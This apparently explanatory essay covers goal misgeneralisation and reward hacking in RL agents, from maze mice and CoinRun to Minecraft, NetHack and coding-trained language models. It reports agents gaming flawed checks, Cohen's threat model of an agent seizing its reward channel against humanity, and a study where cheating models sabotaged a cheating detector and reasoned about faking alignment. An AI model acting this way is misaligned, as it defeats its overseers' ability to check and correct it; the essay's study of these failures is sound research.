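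Agents that had learned about one object and then another also still valued features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned less about the second, much as Kamin's rats learned little about a light when a noise already predicted the shock.

Brown and Young built a model of this, inspired by the Rescorla–Wagner rule. In a simplified version, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the features' values until the rewarded object's value reaches 1. Suppose all features are equally noticeable, and an agent trains first on a red cross and then on a red ring.

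| Training so far | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red ring only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

When the second stage begins, the red ring is already worth 0.5 because it is red. Red and ring share the remaining 0.5, so ring ends with half the value it would have had without the earlier training. This agent would prefer a blue cross to a blue ring, although it was most recently rewarded for reaching a ring.

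The full model also lets some features have more influence than others and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. With 57 adjustable numbers, it predicted the preferences of 298 agents better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried. It also predicted the results of two-stage training after they had fitted it only to agents trained in one stage. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so the order seems to have had a fairly small effect. All the agents learned in the same kind of maze with the same algorithm, so it is not yet clear how far the model applies elsewhere.

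### Varying the training

The obvious remedy is to break the misleading association during training. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels helped greatly. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin placed randomly within only the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level.

The remedy is easy to apply if the designers know what to vary. The team behind the partner-following agent suggested training it with a wider range of partners, which would teach it to be selective about whom it follows. But every training world has many features that never change, and designers may not think to vary the one that will matter.

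Other methods try to work without a list of such features. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several policies that all did well in training and asking a person whenever the policies would act differently. A berry creature could ask for help when it first saw a red stone, because "eat red things" and "eat round things" would lead to different actions. If the policies differ too often, the agent will constantly stop to ask. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent continued to learn in levels where the coin had moved and came to pursue the coin, although it received no reward information there. This method requires access to the changed levels before the agent's behaviour matters.

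### Why a good average can hide a wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied what happens when the levels that expose a wrong goal are present in training but rare. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 999 of every 1,000 mazes, and reaching it earns a reward of 1. A mouse that always goes to the cheese averages 1, while a mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.999. Ordinary training maximises the average reward, so a difference of 0.001 does very little to turn the second mouse into the first. If the cheese is never in the corner after training, the second mouse will score close to 0.

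Their first theorem generalizes this. They scale rewards so that the total in any level lies between 0 and 1, and use α for the share of training levels that expose the wrong goal. A policy that pursues the wrong goal can lose at most α in average reward. Real training always stops short of the best possible average by some small amount ε, so if α is no greater than ε, a policy with the wrong goal can count as fully trained. The theorem shows only that the average does not rule out such a policy, not that training will produce one.

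Their alternative uses regret, which is the difference between the best possible result in a level and the result the agent gets:

regret = best possible reward in the level − agent's expected reward in the level

In minimax-regret training, a part of the training program called the opponent chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to minimize this worst-case regret. The corner-seeking mouse's regret is zero when the cheese is in the corner and about 1 when it is elsewhere. The opponent would therefore give the mouse only mazes with the cheese outside the corner until the mouse learned to follow the cheese.

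A simpler opponent would choose the levels where the agent earns the least reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, and it failed because the opponent tended to choose mazes where walls cut off the cheese. With most mixtures of training levels, about 80 per cent of the mazes it kept were impossible. The agents learned so little that they did poorly even in ordinary mazes. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because no agent could do better in an impossible maze, so the regret there is zero.

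The second theorem guarantees that an agent within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average reward on any mixture of levels the simulator can produce. If the agent can see the whole level, one policy can act optimally in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent within ε of this has a regret of at most ε in every level, so its average regret on any mixture of levels is also at most ε.

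The guarantee is weaker if the agent cannot see everything. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two closed doors and the agent has time to open only one. No policy can do best in both versions of the level, so some regret is unavoidable. The opponent may then keep choosing levels like this, leaving the agent little incentive to improve on others where it could.

### What happened in the grid worlds

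Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three small worlds based on Langosco and colleagues' games. They varied the share of training levels that exposed the wrong goal, from none to all. The table's last column shows how large this share had to be for agents to learn the intended goal when the training levels came from a fixed random mixture.

| World | Ordinary levels | Levels that expose the wrong goal | Share needed with random training |
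|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | cheese in the corner | cheese anywhere | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | cheese on the dish | cheese and dish apart | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | about 10% |

The 2 per cent that was enough in CoinRun would therefore have been too little in two of these worlds. The result for the dish also depended on the mouse's input, in which the researchers had included six copies of the dish and only one of the cheese, to make the dish more tempting. With a single copy of each, even random training was fairly resistant to the wrong goal. The effect of the extra copies is a form of overshadowing, in which a learner links reward mainly to the more noticeable cue.

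They compared random training with two methods that approximate minimax regret. One stores levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and trains on them repeatedly. The other also edits those levels, for example by moving a wall, to make similar ones. In the corner world, both methods produced cheese-seeking mice when only 1 per cent of the original levels exposed the wrong goal, and some versions needed fewer.

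Running random training for longer did not close the gap. In the dish world, at the lowest shares, 1.5 billion steps of random training did less to prevent the wrong goal than 200 million steps of most of the regret methods.

The methods usually have to estimate regret, because the best possible reward in a level is unknown. In these small worlds, the researchers could calculate regret exactly. With the exact figure, the editing method worked well in all three worlds, even when only one level in 100,000 exposed the wrong goal. The more practical estimate replaces the best possible reward with the highest reward the agent has ever earned in that level. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than random training in keys and chests. Suppose a level has three chests that the agent could open, but it has never opened more than one. If it opens one again, its estimated regret is 0, although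 its real regret is about 2, so the opponent skips a level the agent needs.

The methods also usually failed when no training level exposed the wrong goal, since they had no such level to select or copy. Edits that could move the cheese or change the number of keys solved this, but the simulator has to be designed to allow them. Even some mice that generally went to the cheese failed to collect it in certain places in the maze.

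Finally, the opponent relies on the reward being correct in the rare levels it chooses. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in unusual situations. If a rare level offers a large reward for something the designers did not want, an agent that ignores that reward will appear to have high regret, and the opponent will keep presenting the level until the agent learns to exploit the reward.

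## Whether agents come to want reward or the things that came with it, 2022 to 2026

The mice that ran to an empty corner had learned to pursue something that used to come with reward. Researchers disagree about whether far more capable agents would make the same mistake, or would pursue the reward itself and try to take control of whatever sends it, which many call wireheading. Designers need to know which to expect because the precautions differ. They have to vary what comes with reward during training to prevent the mice's mistake, but to prevent wireheading they have to keep agents away from the machinery that delivers reward.

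### Turner's case: reward strengthens whatever came before it

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) offers a test of whether an agent wants reward, based on the agent's choices rather than on what, if anything, it feels. An agent is a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. Turner, who had written a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning and once believed that agents aim at reward, argues that training will not normally produce a reward optimizer.

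The argument starts from how a learning rule uses reward, which is only to change the policy, as in the example with two levers. Reward strengthens whatever produced the action, usually a response to something in the world. Turner imagines a person who presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the parts of the robot's network that recognise trash and move it to the can. If the robot can later predict that pressing the button would change its network, that prediction gives it no reason to press, because no past reward has strengthened any tendency to seek the button.

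An agent could come to pursue reward if predictions of reward already influenced its decisions. Turner compares this to eating pizza while thinking about how rewarding the pizza will be. The reward then strengthens that thought along with the others. But Turner sees no special reason to expect an untrained agent to start with such thoughts. One could equally suppose that the robot started with thoughts about blue walls, if it always worked in a blue room. This comparison is less reassuring than Turner intends, because the mice learned to pursue a corner.

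One objection is that training selects for agents that collect a lot of reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people mostly don't aim at that. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, policies that seek reward, the goal or red things all collect the same reward.

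Watkins and Dayan proved that Q-learning finds the policy that collects the most reward, which would include seizing the reward if that were possible, but their proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. Turner points out that, by the same reasoning, a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world would force a person to travel there and take it. Real agents do not explore like that, and one that tried everything would soon destroy itself.

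Turner also expects a capable agent to protect the aims it already has. An agent that aims to put trash away will not press the button if it can predict that doing so would turn it into an agent that presses buttons. Turner thinks people avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason. He accepts that agents may come to value reward weakly, alongside other things, and that some people value it strongly.

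A note added in 2023 limits the essay's claims to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and do not plan with a learned model of the world. Researchers trained the cheese-seeking mice with one of these methods.

### Objections to Turner's argument

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied below the essay that a system that understands the world well will tend to get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Over time, training should therefore favour systems that choose actions this way. Lukas Finnveden added that what is rewarded nearly always differs a little from the task. With human judges, for example, an agent can usually get slightly more reward by working out what the judge will approve.

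Suppose a judge rewards the wrong outcome in 2 of every 100 tasks. An agent that always does the task properly earns 98 rewards, and one that predicts the judge earns 100. This small difference lasts throughout training, but whether it is enough to favour the second agent depends on how close training comes to the best possible score. Training that stops 3 per cent short of the best average could leave either agent in place, as with the mice that lost almost nothing by always going to the corner.

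Steve Byrnes replied to Finnveden that other pressures in training, such as techniques that favour simpler policies, could outweigh a small difference in reward. If reward and task completion coincide in the first examples an agent meets, Byrnes thinks the agent might come to want either or both, and that it is hard to predict which. Byrnes would therefore weaken Turner's claim from "won't try to maximize reward" to "won't necessarily". Byrnes's version seems better supported, since Turner gives good reasons why reward need not become an agent's aim but weaker reasons why it won't.

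Jacob Cannell thought it would be odd for an agent to foresee how a reward will change its network but not use that foresight to get more reward. Turner answered that people noticed that vices were tempting, and learned to avoid them, long before anyone knew the brain had reward circuits.

Whether an agent comes to want reward also depends on its algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, cites an objection by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The clearest case is an agent that learns to predict reward and is designed to search through possible plans and carry out the one with the highest prediction. In a new situation, its behavior depends on what it has learned to treat as the source of reward.

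### Cohen's case: the message and the thing it reports

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a capable agent will have trouble distinguishing the reward from what the reward was for. They consider an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. If people send it a large reward because something in the world pleases them, it may conclude that sending the reward pleased them, and no observation can refute this conclusion.

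Michael Cohen explained the argument with a thought experiment on the podcast *Hear This Idea*, in the episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Suppose a magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as reward. Everything the agent has experienced fits both the explanation that its reward is the number on the box and the explanation that its reward is the number the camera sees. The agent can find out which is right by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the agent receives a reward of 1, its reward is the number the camera sees.

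From then on, improving the world is a roundabout way to get reward. The agent would do better to ensure that the camera always sees a 1 and nobody can ever interfere. Even a tiny risk of interference lowers its expected reward, so Cohen thinks the agent would keep using resources to reduce that risk, including those people need to grow food. In an article in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

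The argument needs six premises, and each could fail.

| Premise | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent thinks of the same possible sources of reward that people can | It is less capable than people |
| It plans sensibly when unsure, which includes testing the possibilities | It follows fixed habits |
| Its training does not strongly favour the intended explanation | The alternative seems far more complicated to it |
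| Testing costs little | It counts only the next few rewards |
| Its actions could give it lasting control of the reward | People confine it securely |
| A more capable agent can beat a less capable one in any contest it is possible to win | People keep an advantage that skill cannot overcome |

Cohen, quoted in the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, defends the first premise by arguing that if people can work out some possible explanations of where reward comes from, a very advanced agent should notice them too.

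Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the box always shows 0.6, and the agent gives up all reward for the ten steps it takes to prepare the paper, losing 6 in total. If the paper works, the agent gains 0.4 on every later step. At even odds, that is an average gain of 0.2 per step, so the test is worthwhile only if the agent cares about more than 30 steps after it. An agent that counted only the next ten rewards would not run the test. Cohen therefore suggests short horizons as one safeguard, but warns that an agent rewarded for one hour might find a way to break the clock that ends the hour.

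### Where the two sides disagree

Asked about Turner's argument on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen gave two main replies. First, an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another must learn during each game what counts as success. It therefore has to treat something it observes, perhaps the score, as evidence about its goal, and it may be able to interfere with what it observes. Second, Cohen finds it hard to believe that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to get reward.

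The dispute is partly about words. Others would say that an agent just wants to win at chess, while Cohen would say that it believes reward comes only from winning at chess. Cohen accepts that both descriptions can fit the same agent. But the agent can keep that belief only if its training strongly favours it over every other explanation of where reward comes from, and Cohen doubts that this will happen by default.

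Cohen and Turner also have different kinds of agent in mind. The CoinRun agent kept running to the right after researchers moved the coin, which Cohen regards as a failure to test hypotheses. In his view, a more capable agent would try one possible goal, see whether it got a reward, and change its behaviour. But he concedes that an agent cannot do this if it no longer receives rewards after training, and published tests of goal misgeneralisation usually provide none. Turner's argument is strongest for agents in such tests, whose policies no longer change and whose observations do not include the reward, while Cohen's applies to planners that continue to learn what their goal is.

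Cohen says that evolution works slowly and only through lives that creatures have actually lived. It has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, for instance. A training program with a good model of the world could simulate such a situation in advance and train the agent for it. This weakens Turner's comparison, but it assumes that the program would simulate the right situations.

Experiments can do little to test Cohen's argument for now. Cohen doubts that it applies to weaker agents, because people would switch off any agent that visibly tampered with its reward, and an agent that plans would take this into account. The scarcity of signs of wireheading in today's agents is therefore weak evidence against the argument, but the support for it also comes almost entirely from reasoning about its premises. Turner's claim that agents come to pursue things that accompanied reward is easier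 to investigate, because researchers can look inside an agent that pursues such things.

### What the mouse did when the cheese moved

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of the mice that Langosco and colleagues had trained. Turner supervised the study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The mouse's network had 3.5 million adjustable numbers and had trained on 100,000 mazes, all with the cheese somewhere in the 5-by-5 block of squares in the top right corner.

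The researchers then put the cheese anywhere in the maze and looked at mazes where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner. These mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route to any square. What the researchers call the decision square is where the route to the cheese separates from the route to the corner. They sampled 10,000 mazes and left out those with no decision square and those where the cheese was still in its old region. In the remaining 5,239, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time.

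A simple statistical model predicted 82.4 per cent of the mouse's choices from three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the decision square to the cheese in a straight line, and from the decision square to the cheese along the path. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time, so using the distances removed more than a third of the errors. The straight-line distance helped to predict the choice even after the researchers allowed for the distance along the path. Cheese just behind a wall therefore attracted the mouse more than cheese equally far to walk to but further away on the screen.

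Mini and colleagues describe the mouse as pursuing different goals in different circumstances. One could also describe it as following a single rule that weighs how close the cheese is against the pull of the corner. The mouse's recorded choices fit both descriptions.

### Editing the mouse's map

The network processes the picture of the maze in stages. About halfway through, it produces 128 grids of numbers, called channels. Each grid is 16 by 16 and corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. The researchers looked at the grids while moving the cheese around and found 11 channels in which high numbers appeared where the cheese was.

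To find out whether the mouse used these channels, they replaced the numbers in all 11 with numbers the network had produced for a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. In 200 mazes, the mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed 11 per cent of the time when the cheese was in the same place and 40 per cent when it was not. The channels therefore mostly carried the position of the cheese, but also some other information.

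Next, the researchers changed a single number. They set one square of channel 55, one of the 11, to 5.5, as if the cheese were there. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the matching part of the maze. The edit worked less well the farther the target was from the route to the top right corner. Real cheese also attracted the mouse less when it was far from that route.

The researchers measured how well they controlled the mouse by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct move on the way to a target. For example, if a mouse takes the right step with probability 0.9 and then 0.4, the result is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. In 13 by 13 mazes with no cheese, editing channel 55 gave an average of 0.647 over all possible targets, and editing all 11 channels raised it to 0.695. At 0.695 per step, a mouse would follow a ten-step route without a wrong move less than 3 per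 cent of the time, although it could still wander and arrive later. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found.

The researchers also found a way to steer the mouse without knowing which channels mattered. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, and took the difference between the two sets of activations. Subtracting this "cheese vector" as the mouse moved made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the corner made the mouse more likely to go there, but only when added.

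The researchers found that subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Subtracting it may therefore change what the mouse sees more than what it wants, since a map of the cheese's location is not the same as a desire for cheese. The experiments do show that later parts of the network use this map to choose a direction.

The study fits Turner's account, since the network tracks an object that came with reward and steers by it. But the mouse received only an image of the maze, which did not show the reward, so it had no opportunity to learn to pursue the reward signal. The study therefore cannot show what an agent would do if it could see or predict its reward.

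### How 108 training histories shaped what agents valued

Mini and colleagues examined an agent that someone else had trained, while Brown and Young varied the training itself in their 2026 study, which found that one score per object could predict most of an agent's choices. Each maze was 8 by 8 squares. An agent earned 1 for reaching its goal and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it, and an episode ended after 200 steps. Like the mouse, the agents saw only a picture.

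The goals came in three colours (red, blue and black) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring), making 12 objects. The researchers trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black object. They left out blue in this second stage because red and blue each use one colour channel of the picture, so blue goals would have repeated the red results. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in all.

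For the tests, they added green and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, which none of the 108 agents had trained on, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. The 89.73 per cent accuracy in predicting held-out pairs is an average over nearly all of the 298 agents they eventually trained. It excludes near-ties, where an agent split its choices more evenly than 55 to 45.

Shape usually outweighed colour, but not always. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, whereas one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black was the weakest feature, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

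Agents kept values they had learned early in training. An agent that trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross learned to value crosses but still had strong preferences for blue things and diamonds. Brown and Young found the same pattern across the two-stage agents when they compared them with agents whose training differed only in the feature being measured. Agents that had trained on more features also pursued a wider range of objects.

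Agents that already valued one feature of a goal had more difficulty learning to value another. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red even more in the second stage, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Some agents performed no worse when the goal changed because they already pursued a feature of the new goal, so they had little to learn in the second stage.

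### A model of how values form

To predict these preferences from the training history, Brown and Young give each object the value

v = φ·Sw

Here φ is a list of ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, with 1 for each feature the object has and 0 for the rest. w is a list of ten numbers that change during training. S is a table of fixed numbers that determines how quickly the agent learns about each feature and how much training on one feature affects another. The dot means to multiply the matching entries of the two lists and add up the results. If S has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, each entry of w is the value of one feature, and an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape.

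The model treats "reaching nothing" as an option worth 0. When the goal is the only object in the maze, the probability that the agent reaches it is

P = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

Simulated training raises P, but it also includes a bonus for remaining uncertain, with a weight of τ. The bonus stands for the fact that real agents do not become perfect. Changing P by a small amount changes the total of P and the bonus at the rate 1 − τv. The rate is positive while v is below 1/τ and zero when v reaches it, so training stops at

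φ·Sw = 1/τ

All the lists w that satisfy this equation form a plane (a hyperplane, since w has ten entries). When S is the identity, training moves w straight to the nearest point on the plane, so the goal's colour and shape share the remaining gap equally.

For example, suppose S is the identity, 1/τ is 4 and w starts at 0. An agent trains on a red cross until the object's value is 4, so red and cross each get 2. It then trains on a black cross, which is already worth 2 because of its shape. Black and cross split the remaining 2 equally, so black ends at 1 and cross at 3, while red stays at 2.

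| Training | Red | Cross | Black | Value of red cross | Value of black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

After both stages, the red cross is worth 5 to the agent and the black cross 4, although the agent was most recently rewarded for reaching the black one. When both are present, the odds of it choosing the red cross are e⁵ to e⁴, a probability of 0.73. A designer who tested the agent only in mazes with nothing but a black cross would not notice this preference, because the agent goes to the black cross 98 per cent of the time when it is the only object.

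If the two goals share no feature, as with a red cross and a black ring, every feature ends at 2 in either order. This matches the agents' behavior, which depended strongly on order only when the goals shared a feature.

The model also suggests a remedy, which is to include the red cross in the second stage as an unrewarded distractor. The agent then loses reward by choosing it, and training lowers the value of red until the agent reliably picks the black cross. Brown and Young trained another 190 agents with distractors in at least one stage. A version of the model fitted only to agents without distractors predicted the others' preferences almost as well.

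### What the fitted numbers add

The real agents did not treat all features equally. Of the model's 57 adjustable numbers, 55 are in the table S, and the other two are τ and a starting value for w. With the fitted S, and with 1/τ still at 4 and w starting at 0, training on a black cross would give cross a value of about 3.5 and black only 0.5. It would also lower ring's value to about −0.4, even though no ring was present. Brown and Young saw such effects in the agents too.

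The fitted value of 1/τ is about 1.4, well below 4, so the differences between objects are smaller than in the example. With the fitted S and τ, and w again starting at 0, the agent would choose its old goal over the new one with a probability of about 0.6 instead of 0.73, and an effect of this size is easy to miss.

This helps explain why a version of the model that ignored the order of training did nearly as well. The researchers scored each version by how far its predicted probabilities were from the agents' actual choices, with 0 meaning a perfect match.

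| Version of the model | Error for all 298 agents | Error for two-stage agents, after fitting to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of training | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Uses only the last goal | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Gives every outcome the same chance | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The right-hand column is the fairer test of whether order matters, because the models there were fitted to agents with one stage of training. For those agents, the full model and the version without order are the same, so the fitting favors neither. The full model then predicted the two-stage agents somewhat better. In both columns, leaving out the first goal made predictions worse by far more than leaving out order did.

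Predicting an agent's choices from its training is also harder than predicting them from its other choices. The full model correctly predicted the agent's favourite in 79 per cent of pairs, counting only the episodes in which the agent reached one of the two objects. Some of the error comes from assuming that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Scores fitted separately to each agent matched its choices better when every object had its own score (an error of 0.092) than when only the features did (0.125).

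The researchers trained each agent from only one random starting point, so they could not measure how much two agents with the same history would differ. They argue that the many similar histories partly make up for this. All the agents had the same type of network, and none went through more than two stages of training. A network less biased towards shape would need a different S, and one that learned about combinations of features might not fit the formula at all.

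## Agents that start from human knowledge, 2022 to 2026

The agents in Brown and Young's mazes learned what to value only from reward. A person starts a new game already knowing much more, and would see no point in collecting a tool that cannot be used. Since 2022, researchers have increasingly given agents some of this knowledge by training them first on human data, such as videos of people playing or text from the internet, and only then with reward. Human examples mostly show the intended way of doing a task, so one might expect this approach to prevent reward hacking.

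### A crafting table that could not be used

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes how a team at OpenAI taught an agent to play Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and turn them into tools. The internet has many videos of people playing, but they don't show which keys the players pressed. The team paid people to play while a program recorded their actions, and trained a network on these recordings to infer each action from the pictures before and after it. That network labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, and a second network learned from the labelled video to imitate the players.

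The team then used reinforcement learning to train the imitator to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. The paid players managed this in only 12 per cent of games. The agent earned reward for each item needed along the way. A crafting table was worth 1, an iron pickaxe 4 and each diamond pickaxe 8.

Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that found a glitch in the game's recipe book that put an item in its inventory without the agent crafting it. The item was useless, but the reward program counted it as obtained, so the agent got its reward for a crafting table but had no table on which to make a pickaxe.

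In the long run this lost the agent reward, because a real table opened the way to tools, stone, a furnace and iron worth another 16 in total. But early in training an agent seldom gets that far. If the phantom table arrives ten steps sooner than a real one, the time saved is worth about 0.01 at the team's discount factor of 0.999. If an agent with a real table goes on to make a wooden pickaxe, also worth 1, in only one game in a hundred, the chance of a pickaxe is worth at most 0.01 too. An agent that makes the pickaxe in half its games could lose up to 0.5 by taking the phantom.

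This may be why another version of the agent did not fall into the trap. Before using any reward, the team had given it extra training on clips from the early part of the game. It then made 2.5 times as many crafting tables as the general version and did 5.5 times as much crafting overall, but showed no new kinds of behaviour. The researchers hypothesise that its stronger habit of crafting properly led it to the later rewards, which made the glitch unattractive. After reinforcement learning, its reward was about 25 per game, against 13 for the general version, and it made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent of games.

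The hypothesis is plausible, but the team ran each kind of training only once, and the two accounts do not quite agree on how far the general version got. Dharna and colleagues report that it failed to learn even the steps leading to a pickaxe. In the original paper, it mined iron ore, which requires a stone pickaxe, and got stuck only at smelting the ore in a furnace. That paper attributes the failure to the imitator's tiny initial chance of smelting iron. A phantom furnace could also have stopped the agent at that point, but this is a guess.

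Reward training can also erase what an agent learned from people. The team penalised the agent for straying too far from the imitator's behaviour and relaxed the penalty over time. Without the penalty, even the early-game version never got beyond logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. It probably lost the later skills before it could get any reward for using them.

### Eating mould to find the Oracle

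An agent can also get human knowledge through its reward. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used the language model Llama 2 to reward an agent in NetHack, a dungeon game whose real aim is too distant for an agent to learn from. They showed Llama 2 pairs of the short messages the game prints, such as one announcing that a door has opened, and asked which was the better sign of progress. They trained a small network on its answers to give each message a reward. Within a game, a message earned only an eighth of its original reward the second time it appeared and a twenty-seventh the third time, which discouraged loops like the Pokémon agent's endless healing.

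An agent trained only on this reward achieved a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself. It also played more like a person. In NetHack, a player earns points for killing their own pet, and the agent trained on the score killed its pet in 99.4 per cent of games. The agent trained on Llama 2's preferences did so in about a third, although this varied widely between training runs.

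The researchers then set a harder task: finding the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. Reaching the Oracle earned a reward of 50, on top of the rewards for messages. Earlier methods had made no real progress without human demonstrations, but this agent succeeded in 40 per cent of games according to Dharna and colleagues, or about 30 per cent according to the original paper.

The researchers watched it play and found that it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mould, which it killed and ate. The mould made the agent hallucinate, and a hallucinating player in NetHack sees every monster as a randomly chosen creature. The agent then stayed near a monster without attacking it until the monster looked like the Oracle. The program that judged the task checked only what appeared to be next to the agent, so it recorded a success.

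The agent had to wait beside a monster until the monster happened to look like the Oracle, and survive any attacks in the meantime. If the game chose among 300 creatures each turn, a single monster would have about a 28 per cent chance of looking like the Oracle at least once in 100 turns.

An agent rewarded only for finding the Oracle did not discover the trick, probably because it never learned to survive long enough. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", in which two rewards that work acceptably alone can produce bad behaviour together. The term slightly understates the problem with the Oracle reward, which was flawed from the start. Llama 2's preferences made the agent skilled enough to exploit that flaw. Pan and colleagues likewise saw larger networks find loopholes that smaller ones had missed.

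Two further experiments showed that such agents could do the intended task. In one, the researchers counted a success only if the agent was not hallucinating, and agents trained under this rule still found the Oracle, though less often. In the other, they left the flawed check alone and reworded their instructions to Llama 2, keeping almost the same meaning. The resulting agent went down into the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. The new wording had slightly changed which messages earned reward, enough to lead training to a different solution. A designer could not have told from reading the two sets of instructions which one would lead to the mould.

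### When a language model is the one being trained

A language model has far more information about people's intentions than either game agent did, but a badly designed score can still lead to unintended behaviour. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The system kept a puzzle if its labels added a new combination of skills to the archive. The first model began to write comments listing skills that its puzzles did not require, and the second labelled the puzzles accordingly. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code, without the comments.

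In another case, a team at OpenAI trained a language model to write text that a second network would score as positive. Whatever story the model was given, it steered the plot to a wedding party. It had learned from fiction that most stories don't end this way, but the scoring network gave weddings higher scores than other happy events.

Coding tasks are closer to the simulated worlds of earlier agents. The agent works in a simulated computer, where it can read and change files and run commands, and training rewards it if its program passes a set of tests. The intended goal is a working program, but the tests check this imperfectly, so an agent can sometimes earn the reward by making them pass without solving the problem.

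In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat in this way. They took a model already trained on text and told it about some ways of cheating, either in additional training documents or in its instructions. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

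The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to do much worse on tests of unrelated conduct, though nobody had rewarded bad conduct there. When the researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. When they asked about its goals, about half of its answers included reasoning about pretending to share its developers' aims. Safety training based on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still behaved badly when it worked as an agent.

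One remedy was to change a line in the instructions used during training so that they described cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated on more than 99 per cent of the tasks, but the unrelated misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Preventing the cheating also worked, as did safety training on a wider range of situations.

The researchers told the models how to cheat and selected tasks where cheating would be rewarded, so these figures are not estimates for models in ordinary use. The comparison between the two sets of instructions is more informative. Both models learned to cheat, so cheating alone cannot explain why one behaved much worse elsewhere.

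### Why cheating might spread

A learned association would explain the difference. Suppose that when the model cheats on a test, it uses a particular trick and goes against what the user wants. If these two features are equally noticeable to the model, the Rescorla–Wagner rule divides the value of the reward between them, but permission to cheat removes the second feature.

| Instructions during training | Value of the trick | Value of acting against the user's wishes |
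|---|---|---|
| Say nothing about cheating | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Describe cheating as acceptable | 1 | 0 |

The first model would have some tendency to act against the user's wishes the first time it saw an unrelated task, much as a creature that had eaten red berries would expect something of a red stone. The second model would not have this tendency, although it had learned the trick more thoroughly. Real training would not separate the features this cleanly, which could be why some misconduct remained.

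A 2025 study by Betley and colleagues, *Emergent Misalignment*, supports the idea that the apparent purpose of an act matters. They trained language models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models began to give hostile or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. The same code did not have this effect when the requests in the training data said it was for a computer security class.

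A rival explanation is that training may work less by attaching value to features than by changing which character the model plays, since a language model has learned to continue text written by many kinds of people. Suppose the model begins with a 1 per cent chance of playing a dishonest character, who cheats 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise plays an honest one, who cheats 1 per cent of the time. If rewarded cheating acts like evidence about the character, a single instance raises the chance of the dishonest one to about 48 per cent. If cheating is allowed and both characters do it equally often, the chance stays at 1 per cent.

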